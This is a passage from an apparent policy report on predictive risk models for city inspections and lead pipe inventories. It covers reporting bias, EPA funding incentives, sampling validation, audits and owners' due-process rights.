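The city now has 120 records from the first district and 60 from the second. A model trained on these records gives buildings in the first district twice the predicted risk of damage, so the city assigns 120 of its 180 extra inspections there and 60 to the second district. Inspectors choose at random among buildings that nobody has reported. They find about 11 additional damaged buildings in the first district and nine in the second.

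The totals are now 131 and 69, so the first district still looks nearly twice as bad, and the inspections seem to have confirmed the model. If the city had sent every inspector to the higher-scoring district, the totals would have been about 136 and 60, and the apparent gap would have grown.

The inspectors' hit rates would reveal the mistake. In the first district, 9% of the unreported buildings are damaged, compared with 15% in the second, because residents of the second have left more damage unreported. A city that counts only total violations would miss this, but it can discover the difference by comparing violations found per visit and continuing to send some inspectors to low-scoring areas.

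### Measuring reports that nobody made

It is hard to tell a district with little damage from one where people rarely complain. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) found a way to do this using duplicate 311 reports about street trees in New York City.

Once a first report establishes that a tree has fallen, the researchers count how many other people report it before the city inspects or removes it. If two districts each had 50 fallen trees, and each tree was left for ten days after its first report, there would be 500 days of observation per district. If residents of one district made 100 further reports, the rate would be 0.2 a day for each tree, and the first report should come about five days after a tree falls. If residents of the other made 50, the rate would be 0.1 a day and the expected delay ten days. The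 number of fallen trees doesn't affect the estimated delay, because twice as many trees would bring both twice the reports and twice the days of observation.

The analysis covered 223,416 requests from mid-2017 to mid-2020. It adjusted for each tree's size, condition and risk, and excluded repeat calls by the same person. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots or pavements, the estimated delay was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Residents of some census tracts reported problems three times as fast as residents of others.

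Liu and colleagues found that reporting was faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more residents who were white or had degrees, and slower in those with more Black residents. These links were modest when examined one at a time. Reporting rates were about 6% higher for each increase of one standard deviation in the white share of the population. The share of residents in poverty had no clear link with reporting speed, and reporting was slightly faster in areas with more Hispanic residents. Income and race therefore explain only some of the difference between neighbourhoods, and a city that corrected its scores using poverty rates alone would misjudge many areas.

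Slow reporting was only one cause of slow repairs. The city dealt with the most dangerous trees in Manhattan within two days of the problem arising, but took 14 days in Queens. These times include the wait for an inspection and a work crew. In the Bronx, residents reported these trees quickly but the city was slow to respond, so more publicity for 311 would have done little to speed up repairs there.

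New York's parks department was considering several changes in response, including ranking fallen trees by when they probably fell rather than when someone first called, and sending inspectors to areas with few reports. But the method works only for problems that many strangers can see and report independently. It can't correct for uneven reporting of bedbugs or a leaking ceiling inside a flat. It would therefore not fully correct the kind of code-violation data that Savannah used, to which Liu and colleagues' concern about uneven 311 calls also applied.

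Lead data have a different reporting problem because nobody can see a lead service line from the street, so residents have to ask for a test or let an inspector in. *Estimated Childhood Lead Exposure From Drinking Water in Chicago* (Huynh, Chin and Kiang, 2024) found that mostly Black and Hispanic blocks were less likely to have had their water tested but more likely to have lead in it. A city that ranked blocks by the number of bad test results could therefore rank some of the worst ones too low. In Trenton, higher-value homes and owner-occupied homes were more likely to have been inspected, so a model trained on those inspections would have fewer examples from cheap rented housing.

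### A free pipe or a fine

Under-reporting harms different people depending on whether a high score brings help or a penalty. In the example of the two districts, the second gets half as many extra inspections despite having the same amount of damage. Its residents get fewer repairs if inspectors offer them for free, but if inspectors issue fines, owners in the first district are more likely to be fined for the same faults.

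The choice of fairness test also depends on what the list is used for. In the table of Northern and Southern homes, the looser cut-off gives equal recall, which suits a free pipe programme because a wrongly flagged household only has to put up with a visit. If the same list were used for blight notices, 69% of the Southern owners who received one would have done nothing wrong, compared with 27% in the North. But owners of sound buildings would have the same 20% chance of getting a notice in both districts, so whether the notices were fair would depend on which of these figures the city thought mattered more.

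Many building inspections bring a benefit and a burden. When a San José inspector orders a landlord to fix a fire hazard, the tenants are safer and the landlord pays. Rodolfa and colleagues counted such inspections as help, which makes sense for the tenants but less sense for a poor owner living alone in a run-down house, who would have to pay for the repair. A city can relieve that burden by offering a grant with the order, without changing the score.

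### When owners must pay or agree

Even a perfect list can produce unequal results if households have to pay for part of the repair. Suppose crews visit 100 homes in a poor area and find 80 lead lines, then visit 100 homes in a richer area and find 40. If 30% of the owners with lead lines in the poor area can pay to replace the private side of the line, and 80% can in the richer area, the poor area gets 24 full replacements and the richer area gets 32.

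Between 2009 and 2018, the water utility in Washington, D.C., replaced the public side of lead service lines for free when it was working on a street. Owners could have the private side replaced at the same time for about $2,500. If an owner didn't reply, crews replaced only the public side. Replacing only part of a line can be worse than doing nothing, because disturbing the pipe and joining new metal to old lead can release more lead into the water for months.

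*Full Lead Service Line Replacement* (2021), a study of 3,419 replacements in the city, found that the share of full replacements was at least 30 percentage points higher in the richest wards than in the poorest. American University, where some of the researchers worked, described the rates of full replacement as two to three times higher in the highest-income areas. With other factors held constant, an extra $10,000 in a census tract's median income was associated with about 1.3 more full replacements, and the average was 16 per tract.

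Race was a less consistent predictor than income once the study's models included both. The study used neighbourhood incomes, so it can't show which households turned the offer down or why. Cost is still the most likely explanation, particularly since owners requested nearly two-thirds of all replacements, at an average price of $3,200. In 2019, the city began paying for full replacements during its own street work.

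Even free replacement can leave lead lines in place, because someone still has to agree to the work. In Trenton, only 43% of the confirmed private-side lead lines had been replaced by the end of the study. Klemick and colleagues found that lines within the city were about 21 percentage points more likely to be replaced if the owner lived in the property, after allowing for its value and other features. Tenants drink the water but usually need a landlord's permission to replace the pipe, and the landlord may see little benefit in a day of digging.

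Trenton tried two ways of helping owners with the cost. A community group in one poor neighbourhood offered grants with extensive outreach and education, and participation rose substantially, though many confirmed lead lines stayed in the ground. Researchers chose 3,100 other properties and sent half of them a postcard about a city grant for urgent home repairs, including lead pipes. The postcards had no detectable effect. They were in English only, about 15% never arrived, and owners still had to apply to another department. Simply telling people that money was available clearly wasn't enough, but the two trials differed in too many ways to tell which part of the first one worked.

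Milwaukee allocates free lead service line replacements according to the ranking. Owners of buildings with one to four homes have paid nothing since the start of 2024 if the programme includes their property, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service's *Milwaukee Water Works to replace 3800 lead service lines this year* (2026). Owners can request one of a limited number of early replacements, but must pay the full cost of the private side. A well-off family with a baby in a low-scoring neighbourhood can therefore get its line replaced sooner than a poor family nearby.

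Newark required owners to take part, made the work free and set fines for those who refused. This takes the decision away from landlords, so tenants can get a safe pipe even if their landlord ignores letters.

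## How do federal funding rules change what a city gains from looking?

When a utility checks an unknown line and finds copper, its federal replacement deadline gets easier to meet, but its state may get slightly less federal money. This is because EPA counts an unknown line as a whole lead line for the deadline but as a fraction of one for funding.

The number of lines used to set the replacement minimum can differ greatly from the number used for funding. Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin's lead pipe count is falling. But the search isn't over* (2026) reports about 146,000 confirmed lead lines in the state and 181,000 unknown ones. If those numbers didn't change before utilities file their baseline inventories in November 2027, the yearly replacement minimum would be based on about 327,000 lines. Using EPA's funding method, the same article estimates that only about 164,000 lines are lead.

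### The deadline: unknown means lead

EPA (2024) calls the total of lead, hazardous galvanised and unknown lines the replacement pool. In its example, a utility has 3,000 lead lines, 1,500 galvanised and 1,000 unknown, so its pool is 5,500. The utility must replace an average of at least 10% of the pool each year, or 550 lines. If it finds that 350 of the unknown lines are non-lead, the pool shrinks to 5,150 and the annual minimum falls to 515. An unknown line that turns out to be lead stays in the pool, so checking unknown lines can lower the minimum but never raise it.

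This affects the pace of the work more than the total. If all 1,000 unknown lines in the example were sound, the utility would have to replace 4,500 lines whether or not it checked. Without checking, it would have to replace them in a little over eight years instead of ten.

Some utilities will have to check their unknown lines in any case, because they will soon run out of known lead lines to replace. CDM Smith's *Preparing for Lead and Copper Rule Compliance* gives the example of a system with 3,800 unknown lines and, by implication, only 200 known lead lines. It would have to replace at least 400 lines a year. If it checked 2,000 of the unknown lines and found that half needed no replacement, the minimum would fall to 300 a year.

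A utility has the opposite incentive for lines it has already recorded as non-lead, including those it classified with a model, as New York City did. Checking one of these lines can only leave the pool unchanged or add that line to it.

All of this depends on the court upholding the LCRI, which utilities have challenged. The rule stays in force in the meantime, and CDM Smith guesses that a decision may come in spring 2027.

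### The allotment: unknown means partly lead

Congress provided $15 billion for lead line replacement between 2022 and 2026. EPA gives the money to states, and the states mostly lend it to water systems at low interest. Each state gets at least 1% of the available funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lead Service Lines (LSLs) Replacement*. The states that EPA estimates have the most lead lines get more.

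Ricou and Epstein (2026), in *Don't look now*, worked out the formula from EPA's memoranda and tables, and their version reproduces every state's published percentage. A state's projected lead is

P = L + ρU, where ρ = L ÷ (L + N)

L is the number of lines recorded as lead or hazardous galvanised, N is the number recorded as non-lead, and U is the number whose material is unknown. ρ is the lead share among lines of known material, and EPA assumes the unknown lines have the same share. Nationally, EPA (2025) projects 4 million lead lines. States have reported 3 million of these, and EPA estimates the other million by applying this kind of ratio to unknown lines.

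Now suppose a utility checks one unknown line, and that a share r of such lines turn out to be lead. The state loses the credit of ρ that it had for the unknown line and gains, on average, r of a confirmed one. The check also changes the ratio. It adds r lead lines on average to L and one line to L + N, so ρ changes by about (r − ρ) ÷ (L + N), and EPA applies the new ratio to all the remaining unknown lines. Adding the two effects gives

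change in P ≈ (r − ρ) × (1 + U ÷ (L + N))

The state therefore loses by checking whenever its unknown lines are less likely to be lead than its known ones. For example, a hypothetical state might have 100,000 lead lines, 900,000 non-lead lines and 500,000 unknown lines, of which 4% are really lead. Lead makes up 10% of its known lines, so its projected lead is 10% of all 1.5 million lines, or 150,000. Checking one more unknown line changes that projection by (0.04 − 0.10) × 1.5 = −0.09 lines on average. A check that finds lead adds 1.35 lines, but 96% of checks find none, and each of those subtracts 0.15.

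The loss also corrects an overpayment. This state actually has 120,000 lead lines, and its projected count would fall to that number if its utilities checked every unknown line. The state could keep the excess money for as long as those lines went unchecked. A state whose unknown lines were more likely to be lead than its known ones would get too little money until its utilities checked the unknown lines.

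The Environmental Policy Innovation Center (EPIC), which campaigns for faster lead pipe replacement, made a similar criticism earlier. EPIC's *Fixing Bottlenecks in Lead Pipe Funding* compares New Mexico and Pennsylvania, where utilities had reported 63% and 61% of lines as unknown. Pennsylvania's unknown lines are much more likely to be lead because its housing is older, but EPA's ratio doesn't account for age.

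### What a check costs a state

To estimate r, Ricou and Epstein followed 66,414 water systems through six quarterly releases of the national inventory. Nineteen states get more than the minimum allotment, and eight of them had enough data for an estimate. In three of the eight, checking a line clearly reduced the expected allotment, by $75.50 a year in Indiana, $57.32 in Michigan and $30.51 in Minnesota. The results for the other five were too uncertain to show a gain or a loss, although the estimate for Illinois was a gain.

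Some of the losses may be too high. Ricou and Epstein measured the net change in recorded lead lines, which was negative in ten of the 20 states they could measure, including some at the minimum. Utilities there may have been replacing lead lines or correcting records at the same time. They set r to zero in those states, apparently including Indiana. If some of Indiana's unknown lines are lead, its loss is smaller than $75.50.

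In the other 31 states, checking a line has no effect on the annual grant. EPIC's *2026 Lead Pipe Funding* reports that they all received the 1% minimum again in 2026, about $27.5 million each. Utah got the same minimum after its utilities had resolved 21,137 unknown lines without finding any lead.

### Filing nothing

Some systems have not filed an inventory. The EPA memorandum *Fiscal Year 2026 Lead Service Line Replacement Allotments* (Kramer, 2026) confirms that the agency assumes these systems have only non-lead lines. Ricou and Epstein counted 6,716 such systems, serving about 4.5 million people.

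This assumption also lowers the ratio that EPA applies to everyone else's unknown lines. Suppose the invented state has one more system, with 200,000 lines, of which 4% are lead. The state's projected lead depends on what that system files:

| What the system files | State's projected lead lines |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 141,667 |
| "Unknown" for every line | 170,000 |
| The true material of every line | 153,000 |

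The real total is 128,000. The state does best if the system files an inventory but doesn't look at any pipes.

EPA's position is that it must allot money ["commensurate with"](#) each state's needs and relies on states to report accurately.

EPA's *Florida and Texas LSL Corrective Actions* sets out that position and explains why the agency took back $314 million from two states whose reports had been unreliable. Florida's projected number of lead lines fell from 1,159,000 to 64,000 once its surveyed water systems had filed inventories, according to EPA (2025). In Texas, one system's mistake accounted for nearly 99% of the lead lines the state reported. EPA OIG, the agency's internal watchdog, had criticised EPA in 2024 for dividing the money using unverified figures.

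### Why adjusting the formula isn't enough

Ricou and Epstein prove that no fixed formula based only on states' own counts can both direct money to lead lines and keep a state's expected payment the same when the state checks a line.

EPA could make checking financially neutral in every state only by paying the same amount for every pipe, whatever it was made of, because it doesn't know *r*, the share of unknown lines that are lead, which varies from state to state. Suppose a state gets *a* dollars for one more lead line, *b* for one more non-lead line and *c* for one more unknown line. Checking an unknown line leaves the state's expected funding unchanged if *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* = *c*. If that must hold both where *r* is 2% and where it is 20%, subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.18(*a* − *b*) = 0. So *a* equals *b*, and *c* equals both.

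EPIC proposes estimating the chance of lead from facts such as housing age, and then reducing the allotments of states with incomplete inventories. Ricou and Epstein object that both adjustments would depend on what states file, and that states would still be penalised for checking lines. The objection about checking seems too strong. Suppose EPA credited the invented state's unknown lines at their true rate of 4%, then multiplied the total by the share of lines with a known material. Checking one more line would raise the result by about 0.08 of a line. But recording that line as non-lead without checking it would raise the result by about 0.05, so the state could also gain from careless paperwork.

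### Paying by random audit

Ricou and Epstein would instead have crews check a random sample of each state's unknown lines and use the share found to be lead as the credit for the rest. In the invented state, the audit should find that about 4% are lead, which gives the correct total of 120,000 lead lines. If utilities then dug at the 50,000 likeliest homes and found 10,000 lead lines, recorded lead would rise to 110,000. The remaining 450,000 unknown lines would contain another 10,000 lead lines, so a new audit should find about 2.2%, and the total would still be 120,000.

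Separate samples would cover lines already recorded as lead and lines missing from every inventory. Utilities would do the digging but couldn't choose the sample. Each utility would first publish a code computed from its list of lines, so that any later change to the list could be detected. The agency would then publish a random number that determined which lines to check. There would be a separate bonus for each verified line, whatever the crew found.

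The audit would cover 63,510 lines nationwide and cost $33.3 million, or 1.23% of one year's funds. That assumes $524 a line, which looks low beside the $2,200 Cleveland pays for an inspection. At Cleveland's price, the audit would cost about $140 million, or 5% of a year's funds. That is still a small share, given that Ricou and Epstein expect the new method to move about $271 million a year between states. Their figures for individual states are much less certain, because nobody has run the audit. They expect Florida's allotment to rise from $32.8 million, but their estimates range from $27.9 million to $274.1 million.

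Ricou and Epstein would use predictive models to choose which pipes to investigate and to plan the audit sample, but not to set the payment. The models learn from the lines that utilities have checked, and the selection of those lines already biases their predictions. If payments depended on those predictions, a state could raise its predicted lead, and get more money, by sending crews to the most suspicious homes first.

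### Vulnerable communities have more unknown lines

Giving no credit for unknown lines would be a simpler way to stop rewarding cities for not identifying their lines, but it would shift money away from the places with the poorest records. Ricou and Epstein found that the share of unknown lines was 9.7 percentage points higher in systems serving the most vulnerable populations than in those serving the least vulnerable. Partly for that reason, the current formula assigns $14.47 per person to the most vulnerable tenth and $1.83 to the least vulnerable. Under the audit method, the most vulnerable tenth would still get about seven times as much per person as the least vulnerable.

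Each state chooses its own projects, so these amounts show whose pipes bring money into a state but not who gets new pipes. The researchers also had vulnerability data for only about a third of the systems that hadn't filed.

### How much of this reaches a city?

The funding penalty affects a city only indirectly. Suppose a Michigan city checks 1,000 unknown lines and finds that 960 are non-lead. At Ricou and Epstein's estimate for the state, Michigan would lose about $57,000 a year. If the city normally received a tenth of the state's money, its share of the loss would be about $5,700. Under the deadline rule, the same checks would lower the city's yearly minimum by 96 replacements. At EPIC's assumed $12,500 per line, the city could postpone $1.2 million of work a year. So once the deadline rule takes effect in November 2027, a city will have much more to gain from looking than to lose.

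The penalty could matter more to state officials, who decide how hard to press utilities for better inventories. Ricou and Epstein tested whether states had responded to it, but the test was uninformative, so their paper shows that the incentive exists, but not that it has changed behaviour. Wisconsin, which has a lot of money at stake, is encouraging utilities to look. EPIC's *LSL Policy Lowdown* (2026) reports that the state is offering free technical help with inventories and guidance on classifying unknown lines statistically.

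Epstein's employer, CDM Smith, works on lead line replacement and could benefit if utilities investigated more pipes. The paper discloses this and states that the firm had no role in the research. The formula is easy to check against EPA's published method, but the estimates of r and of the cost of an audit depend more on the researchers' choices.

The timing also limits the penalty. EPA based the 2026 allotments, the last annual round under the 2021 infrastructure law, on inventories from the end of 2025. Checking a line now can't change those grants, but it could still affect EPA's redistribution of unused money, which EPIC expects to continue until at least 2028, and any new programme that Congress funds with the same formula.

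## Who can see, check and challenge a score?

State regulators have the most control over a model that declares pipes lead-free, because a utility needs their approval to use the results. Auditors, courts and residents can also check a score, but only if the utility has kept it and will show it to them. Building owners have some extra protection, because a city that wants to fine them or take their property needs evidence about the building itself.

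### EPA's advice to utilities and states

In August 2026, EPA encouraged utilities to use predictive models, including AI, to identify their pipes, and encouraged state regulators to allow it. The agency tied this advice to its aim of making the United States the world's AI capital. EPA set no minimum accuracy for the models, so each state decides whether to approve one and what evidence to ask for.

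The models EPA describes can be very simple. If a utility inspected a random sample of its unknown lines and found no lead, the state could let it record the rest as non-lead. If it found lead, the utility could divide the town into areas, each developed by one builder at one time, and sample each area.

A state can also accept staff experience as evidence. In EPA's invented example, an operator signs a statement that they have not seen a lead line in 23 years. The operator and three colleagues have seen about 500 lines between them, and the state lets the utility record every line as non-lead. Staff mostly saw those lines during repairs and maintenance, so the sample is large but not random. The utility must still check a random 20% of its lines afterwards.

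### Rules in Massachusetts, Wisconsin and Oregon

The Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's *Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling Guidance for Evaluating Unknown Service Lines* (2025) covers both random sampling and machine-learning models. The Oregon Health Authority's *Statistical Guidance for Evaluating Unknown Service Lines* (2024) covers only random sampling. So does the Wisconsin DNR's *Guidance for Using Statistical Analysis to Evaluate Unknown Service Lines*, which the state released in August 2026, according to EPIC.

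| | Massachusetts | Wisconsin | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use sampling | Mostly systems with no known lead | Systems with no lead now or in the past, for the street side only | Systems with no lead in their records |
| Confidence level | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Share of the sample that needs a physical inspection | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| If the sample finds lead | Sampling ends, but the utility may try a model | Sampling ends | The utility must ask the regulator, and sampling may end |
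| Later errors that return all lines to "unknown" | Over 1% for sampling, over 5% for a model | Over 1% | No limit given |

The same confidence level can be based on very different amounts of digging. A Massachusetts water system with 20,000 service lines needs a random sample of 377, but it has to inspect only about 75 of them and can use records for the rest. If all 377 were inspected and none were lead, the utility could be 95% confident that less than 0.8% of its lines were lead. If only 75 were inspected and none were lead, that limit would be 3.9%, or nearly 800 lines, unless the records were reliable enough to lower it.

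Massachusetts also sets cut-offs for model scores. A utility must record a line as lead if its chance of lead is 80% or higher, and may clear it if the chance is 15% or lower. Lines in between stay unknown. The state labels a cleared line as one that "definitely does not contain lead", even though its chance of lead can be as high as 15%.

The 5% error limit should discourage utilities from clearing many such lines, but it may be hard to enforce. Suppose a utility clears 1,000 lines that each have a 10% chance of lead. Crews later check 60 of them during other work and find lead at six. Those six errors are 10% of the lines checked but only 0.6% of the model's predictions, which is the share the guidance refers to. Dividing errors by the number of lines checked would make the limit much more effective.

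A Massachusetts utility with only a few lead lines can have no approved alternative to records and inspections. One lead line generally rules out sampling, and a model needs many more examples. MassDEP calls this being in "limbo". Requiring records and inspections is reasonable here, since the utility knows it has some lead but can't predict where.

Since July 2025, Massachusetts has required written approval before any of this work starts. MassDEP's *Reminders of Statistical Analysis Requirements* (2026) added that utilities can't treat modelled lines as non-lead in letters to customers until the state has accepted their report. That stops a household from getting a reassuring letter that the utility later has to withdraw.

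### What a clean sample proves

The LCRI requires utilities to check a random sample of the lines they have recorded as non-lead. EPA excludes lines that crews have already seen at two points, lines that records show were installed after a lead ban, and lines that replaced lead or hazardous galvanised pipe. The rest form the validation pool. A utility with 1,000 lines in the pool must check 200, and one with 2,150 must check 341. No utility has to check more than 384.

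These numbers come from the formula that pollsters use to estimate a share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. For a pool of N lines, it gives about 384 ÷ (1 + 383/N), and EPA uses the answer for the top of each size band. Finding no lead at all proves more than the five-point margin suggests. If a share p of the lines are lead, the chance that 341 random checks all miss them is

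(1 − p)^341

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.9%. A utility that finds no lead can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 19 of its 2,150 lines are lead. The exact figure is 17, because the crews have already ruled out the 341 lines they saw.

| Lines in the pool | Random checks | Lead lines that could remain after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 8 |
| 100 | 20 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 13 |
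| 2,150 | 341 | 17 |
| 50,000 | 381 | about 390 |

In a small system, a sample with no lead lines is weak evidence on its own that the other lines aren't lead. Wisconsin uses the same sample sizes, and its suggested letter to customers says the utility is 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unknown lines are lead. For a utility that inspects 20% of its unknown lines, that claim holds only if it has more than about 1,300 of them. A utility with 100 unknown lines that inspects that share could say with the same confidence only that 12% or fewer are lead. Wisconsin limits the method to systems whose staff already believe there is no lead, so the letter may well be right, but the sample alone doesn't justify its claim.

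A clean sample also can't show where any remaining lead is. EPA's *Lead and Copper Rule Service Line Inventory and Replacement Policy* (2025), which applies in Wyoming and on tribal lands in the region, acknowledges that a system-wide sample doesn't show how individual areas differ from the average. If all 17 remaining lead lines were on one old street, households there would face a very high risk even though the average across the system was below 1%.

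The federal check may barely test a model in a large city, because it samples from a pool of lines cleared by every method. New York City cleared 43,215 lines with a model and lists roughly 378,000 as non-lead from old records. If all of these entered the pool, only about 39 of the 384 checks would be on lines the model cleared. Even if 3% of those lines were lead, there would be about a 30% chance that the 39 checks found none. The city could avoid this by drawing a separate sample for each method.

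When a check finds lead, the utility has to report it, correct the inventory and do whatever the state requires. EPA recommends working out whether the mistake was isolated or the method was at fault. One lead line among the 341 checked would suggest about six in the pool of 2,150, though there could be 30. Finding the others takes more work, because the sample is designed to test the method. MassDEP (2025) gives the example of a system that has recorded 3,000 lines as non-lead when 200 of them are hazardous galvanised lines. Checking 341 would find about 23 of the 200 and leave the other 177 households with the wrong information.

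Most utilities have until the end of 2034 to finish these checks. A utility that completes equally strict checks before November 2027 can ask the state to waive the later round. Wisconsin's sampling wouldn't automatically qualify, because it requires inspecting only one point on each line and the federal check requires two. A utility that trains its model on these early inspections shouldn't also cite them as proof that the model works.

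### Homes that crews can't enter

These calculations assume that every line in the pool is equally likely to be checked. If crews choose the easiest homes, or the ones where they expect copper, they could find no lead in 341 visits and still learn little about the rest of the pool.

A random sample can be biased even when the utility follows the rules. If crews need to enter private property and can't, EPA tells the utility to pick another line at random, so homes where nobody lets the crew in drop out of the sample. These homes may differ from the others, since Trenton's rented homes were less likely to have had an inspection.

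Suppose crews can't get into 645 of the 2,150 homes, and 19 of those have lead lines. Three of the other 1,505 homes also have lead lines. A random sample of 341 homes from all 2,150 would have about a 2% chance of missing all 22 lead lines. If crews substitute an accessible home for every inaccessible one in the sample, that chance rises to about 46%. A utility should therefore report how many homes it substituted and where the inaccessible ones were. It can also check the public side of the line at those homes, though this won't reveal lead on the private side.

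### What the auditors looked for

New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the state's lead-pipe programme in January 2026. Newsday reported that municipalities had returned $7 million of a $30 million grant programme unspent, and that some lines still marked "unknown" had already been replaced. The state's method of awarding grants also meant that some places with high rates of elevated lead in children lost out to places with lower rates. The health department replied that success depends on the water suppliers as well as its guidance.

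The auditors also found that 951 of the state's 2,951 water systems had missed the October 2024 inventory deadline, according to Route Fifty's *Data will be key to lead pipe removal efforts, nonprofit says* (2026). They examined whether the inventory was accurate but, as Sohail points out, didn't examine the entries that utilities had made with predictive models. New York City alone had filed more than 43,000 such entries by June 2025, the last month the audit covered.

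Most states don't publish the method behind each entry, so outsiders couldn't repeat Sohail's audit in those states. Even in New York, 23 of the 153 localities in the audit had no physical checks to compare with their models' 40,468 entries. The comptroller's staff could go further by asking utilities for the original scores and sending crews to a sample of addresses.

Auditors can also examine how a city chooses where to inspect. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit of the New York City Department of Environmental Protection’s Leak Detection* examined whether the department was expanding its pipe surveys systematically and according to risk. It attributed the lack of a comprehensive strategy to poor planning, too few resources and limited data. Auditors could ask the same question about a lead-pipe or housing-inspection programme, and could answer much of it by comparing the ranked list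 with the crews' work orders.

To challenge a score, people first need to know that a model exists. New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires agencies to report each year on algorithmic tools that materially affect the public's rights, benefits or safety. A model that decides whether a household gets a lead warning would seem to qualify. However, City & State (2026) reported that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, three years after a state audit criticised its oversight of them.

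### Flint's public map

In Flint, a resident asked the modellers for a map of what they knew about the city's pipes. NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*, by one of the map's makers, describes the result. Residents can click on a home to see the known or likely material of its pipe, when crews inspected it and when they replaced any lead. The site also links to the form for permitting an inspection. The map appeared as pipe work restarted after a COVID-19 pause, when the city still needed permission from many owners.

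NRDC argues that residents have a right to know what their pipes are made of, and that people who know they have a likely lead line can protect themselves until it is replaced. This information is most useful to tenants, who can buy a filter without a landlord's permission but usually can't replace the pipe. A public map also lets neighbours notice mistakes. Someone on the street may know, for example, that crews have just replaced a line the map shows as copper.

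Rochester's city map lets residents look up their pipe material and follow replacement projects. A statewide map from the New York League of Conservation Voters Education Fund has filters for legislative districts, so politicians can see how many of their voters have lead lines. One of the group's leaders said this makes the problem "very real for legislators", according to Route Fifty. The statewide map shows 285,755 lead lines and another 966,085 that could be lead.

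The case against publishing scores is weaker for pipes than for buildings. Federal rules already require utilities to make their pipe inventories public, so a score mostly adds an estimate of how uncertain a pipe's public label is. Publishing the score could still lower a home's price. If a buyer expects to pay $10,000 for a new line, a 40% chance of lead might reasonably take $4,000 off the offer. But without the score, the buyer would bear that risk unknowingly, and a promise of free replacement would remove most of the cost for both buyer and seller.

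Publishing blight scores by address could attract thieves and speculators, because a high score may reveal that a house is probably empty or that its owner is behind on tax. It could also put off buyers and lenders, making the predicted decline more likely. A city could instead publish the accuracy of its list and the results by neighbourhood, and show each owner their own property's score.

False reassurance is a problem for pipes too. A map that colours a home green for "likely copper" hides the difference between a 1% and a 15% chance of lead. Massachusetts partly addresses this by requiring letters about unknown lines to give the chance of lead, either exactly or in a band such as 20% to 30.99%. Households with lower scores don't get that letter once the state accepts the line as non-lead. Wisconsin recommends writing to such households too, explaining how many lines crews sampled and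 offering an inspection on request.

It is unclear how many people act on this information. NRDC's account gives no figures on whether Flint's map led more owners to allow inspections or more residents to use filters. Trenton's postcards about repair grants had no detectable effect, but the application was complicated and the postcards didn't tell owners how likely their own pipe was to be lead. Flint's map, by contrast, put the permission form one click away from the result. A city could cheaply test whether scores prompt action by sending half its households a letter with their score and the other half the usual letter, then comparing how many in each group book an inspection.

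Residents can sometimes correct a pipe record. In the areas covered by its 2025 policy, EPA lets utilities accept a customer's photograph and description of the line, along with the result of a simple test. Lead looks shiny and silver when scratched with a coin, and a magnet won't stick to it. This evidence usually identifies only the private side of the line, since few people can see the pipe under the street.

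### What a city owes an owner

A high score can justify sending an inspector to a building. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the US Supreme Court ruled that housing inspectors generally need a warrant if an occupant refuses to let them in, but that a judge can grant one based on the type of building, the time since the last inspection or the condition of the area, without evidence about the particular home's condition. A score based on similar facts might well meet that standard, though the Court wasn't considering a statistical model.

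The same score shouldn't be enough for a fine. In Cincinnati, inspectors found violations at 70% of the high-ranked properties they visited. If that rate had held across the whole list and the city had fined every owner on it without an inspection, 30 in every 100 would have been fined without a violation. In Savannah, a high score isn't one of the conditions in the legal definition of blight, so the city would still have to show that the property meets at least two of them.

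Before a city takes or demolishes a building, the Constitution's guarantee of due process normally entitles the owner to notice and a chance to object. If a building is about to collapse, the city can usually act first and hear the owner afterwards. In other cases, courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process the owner gets. They weigh what the owner could lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the burden on the government. A model's hit rate is direct evidence about the risk of a mistake, so an owner has good reason to ask for it.

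A letter may not be enough notice. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), Arkansas sold a man's house for unpaid tax after its certified letters came back unclaimed. The Supreme Court ruled that the state should have taken further reasonable steps, such as posting a notice on the door. This matters for lists like Savannah's, where nearly every property the officials' model flagged had unpaid tax and many may have been empty.

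To prepare an objection, an owner needs to know what condition the inspector found, when, and which part of the code it violates. A photograph and a repair deadline would also help. If a score affected the decision, the city should disclose that in the notice and list the records used to calculate the score, because the owner may be the only person who knows that a tax debt has been paid or that a complaint was about the house next door.

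Secret scores are harder to defend in court. In 2017, a federal judge in Texas allowed Houston teachers to pursue a due-process claim against their school district, which had rated them with a private company's formula. The teachers couldn't check their scores because the company treated the formula as a trade secret. The case ended in a settlement, so it doesn't bind other courts, but a property owner could make a similar argument against a city that relied on a secret blight score. The argument would be much weaker if an inspector had seen and photographed the damage.

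After a hearing in New Orleans had established violations, the supervisor's ratings on the scorecard could still determine whether the building was demolished. An owner who can contest the violations but never sees those ratings cannot correct a mistake in them. The director's final approval is a safeguard only if the director considers more than the recommended number.

### What to put in the contract

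Many of these checks depend on what a city can get from its supplier. Sohail observes that the vendor is usually in the best position to test a model, while the utility has little reason to pay for a test that might invalidate an inventory it has already filed. A contract can require the vendor to give the city the scores and test results, but because the utility has little incentive to test, a regulator or auditor also needs to ask for them.

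Massachusetts already requires a utility that uses a model to report to the state how it built the model, which lines it used for training, how it chose them and how the model performed. MassDEP also bars utilities from using another system's data to train or test the model. This protects a town from a model that works only elsewhere, but it also rules out models like Laven's water-main model, which was trained on other utilities' records.

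A city can ask for similar terms when it buys a model. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José helped to start, publishes a fact sheet for AI vendors to complete, with questions about training data, performance and known weaknesses. For a repair model, the contract should also give the city the score for every address in a usable file, the right to publish test results, and the right to let an outside auditor rerun the test. The vendor could keep its source code private, because an auditor can measure hit rates and calibration without it.

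The city should also own the scores after the contract ends. In Flint, a clause requiring delivery of the address-level file would have made it easy to settle the dispute over what the modellers gave AECOM.

### The minimum record

An outsider can check most of what matters about a programme with five facts for each address.

| Record | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|
| Score | Whether sites given a 30% chance have the defect about 30% of the time |
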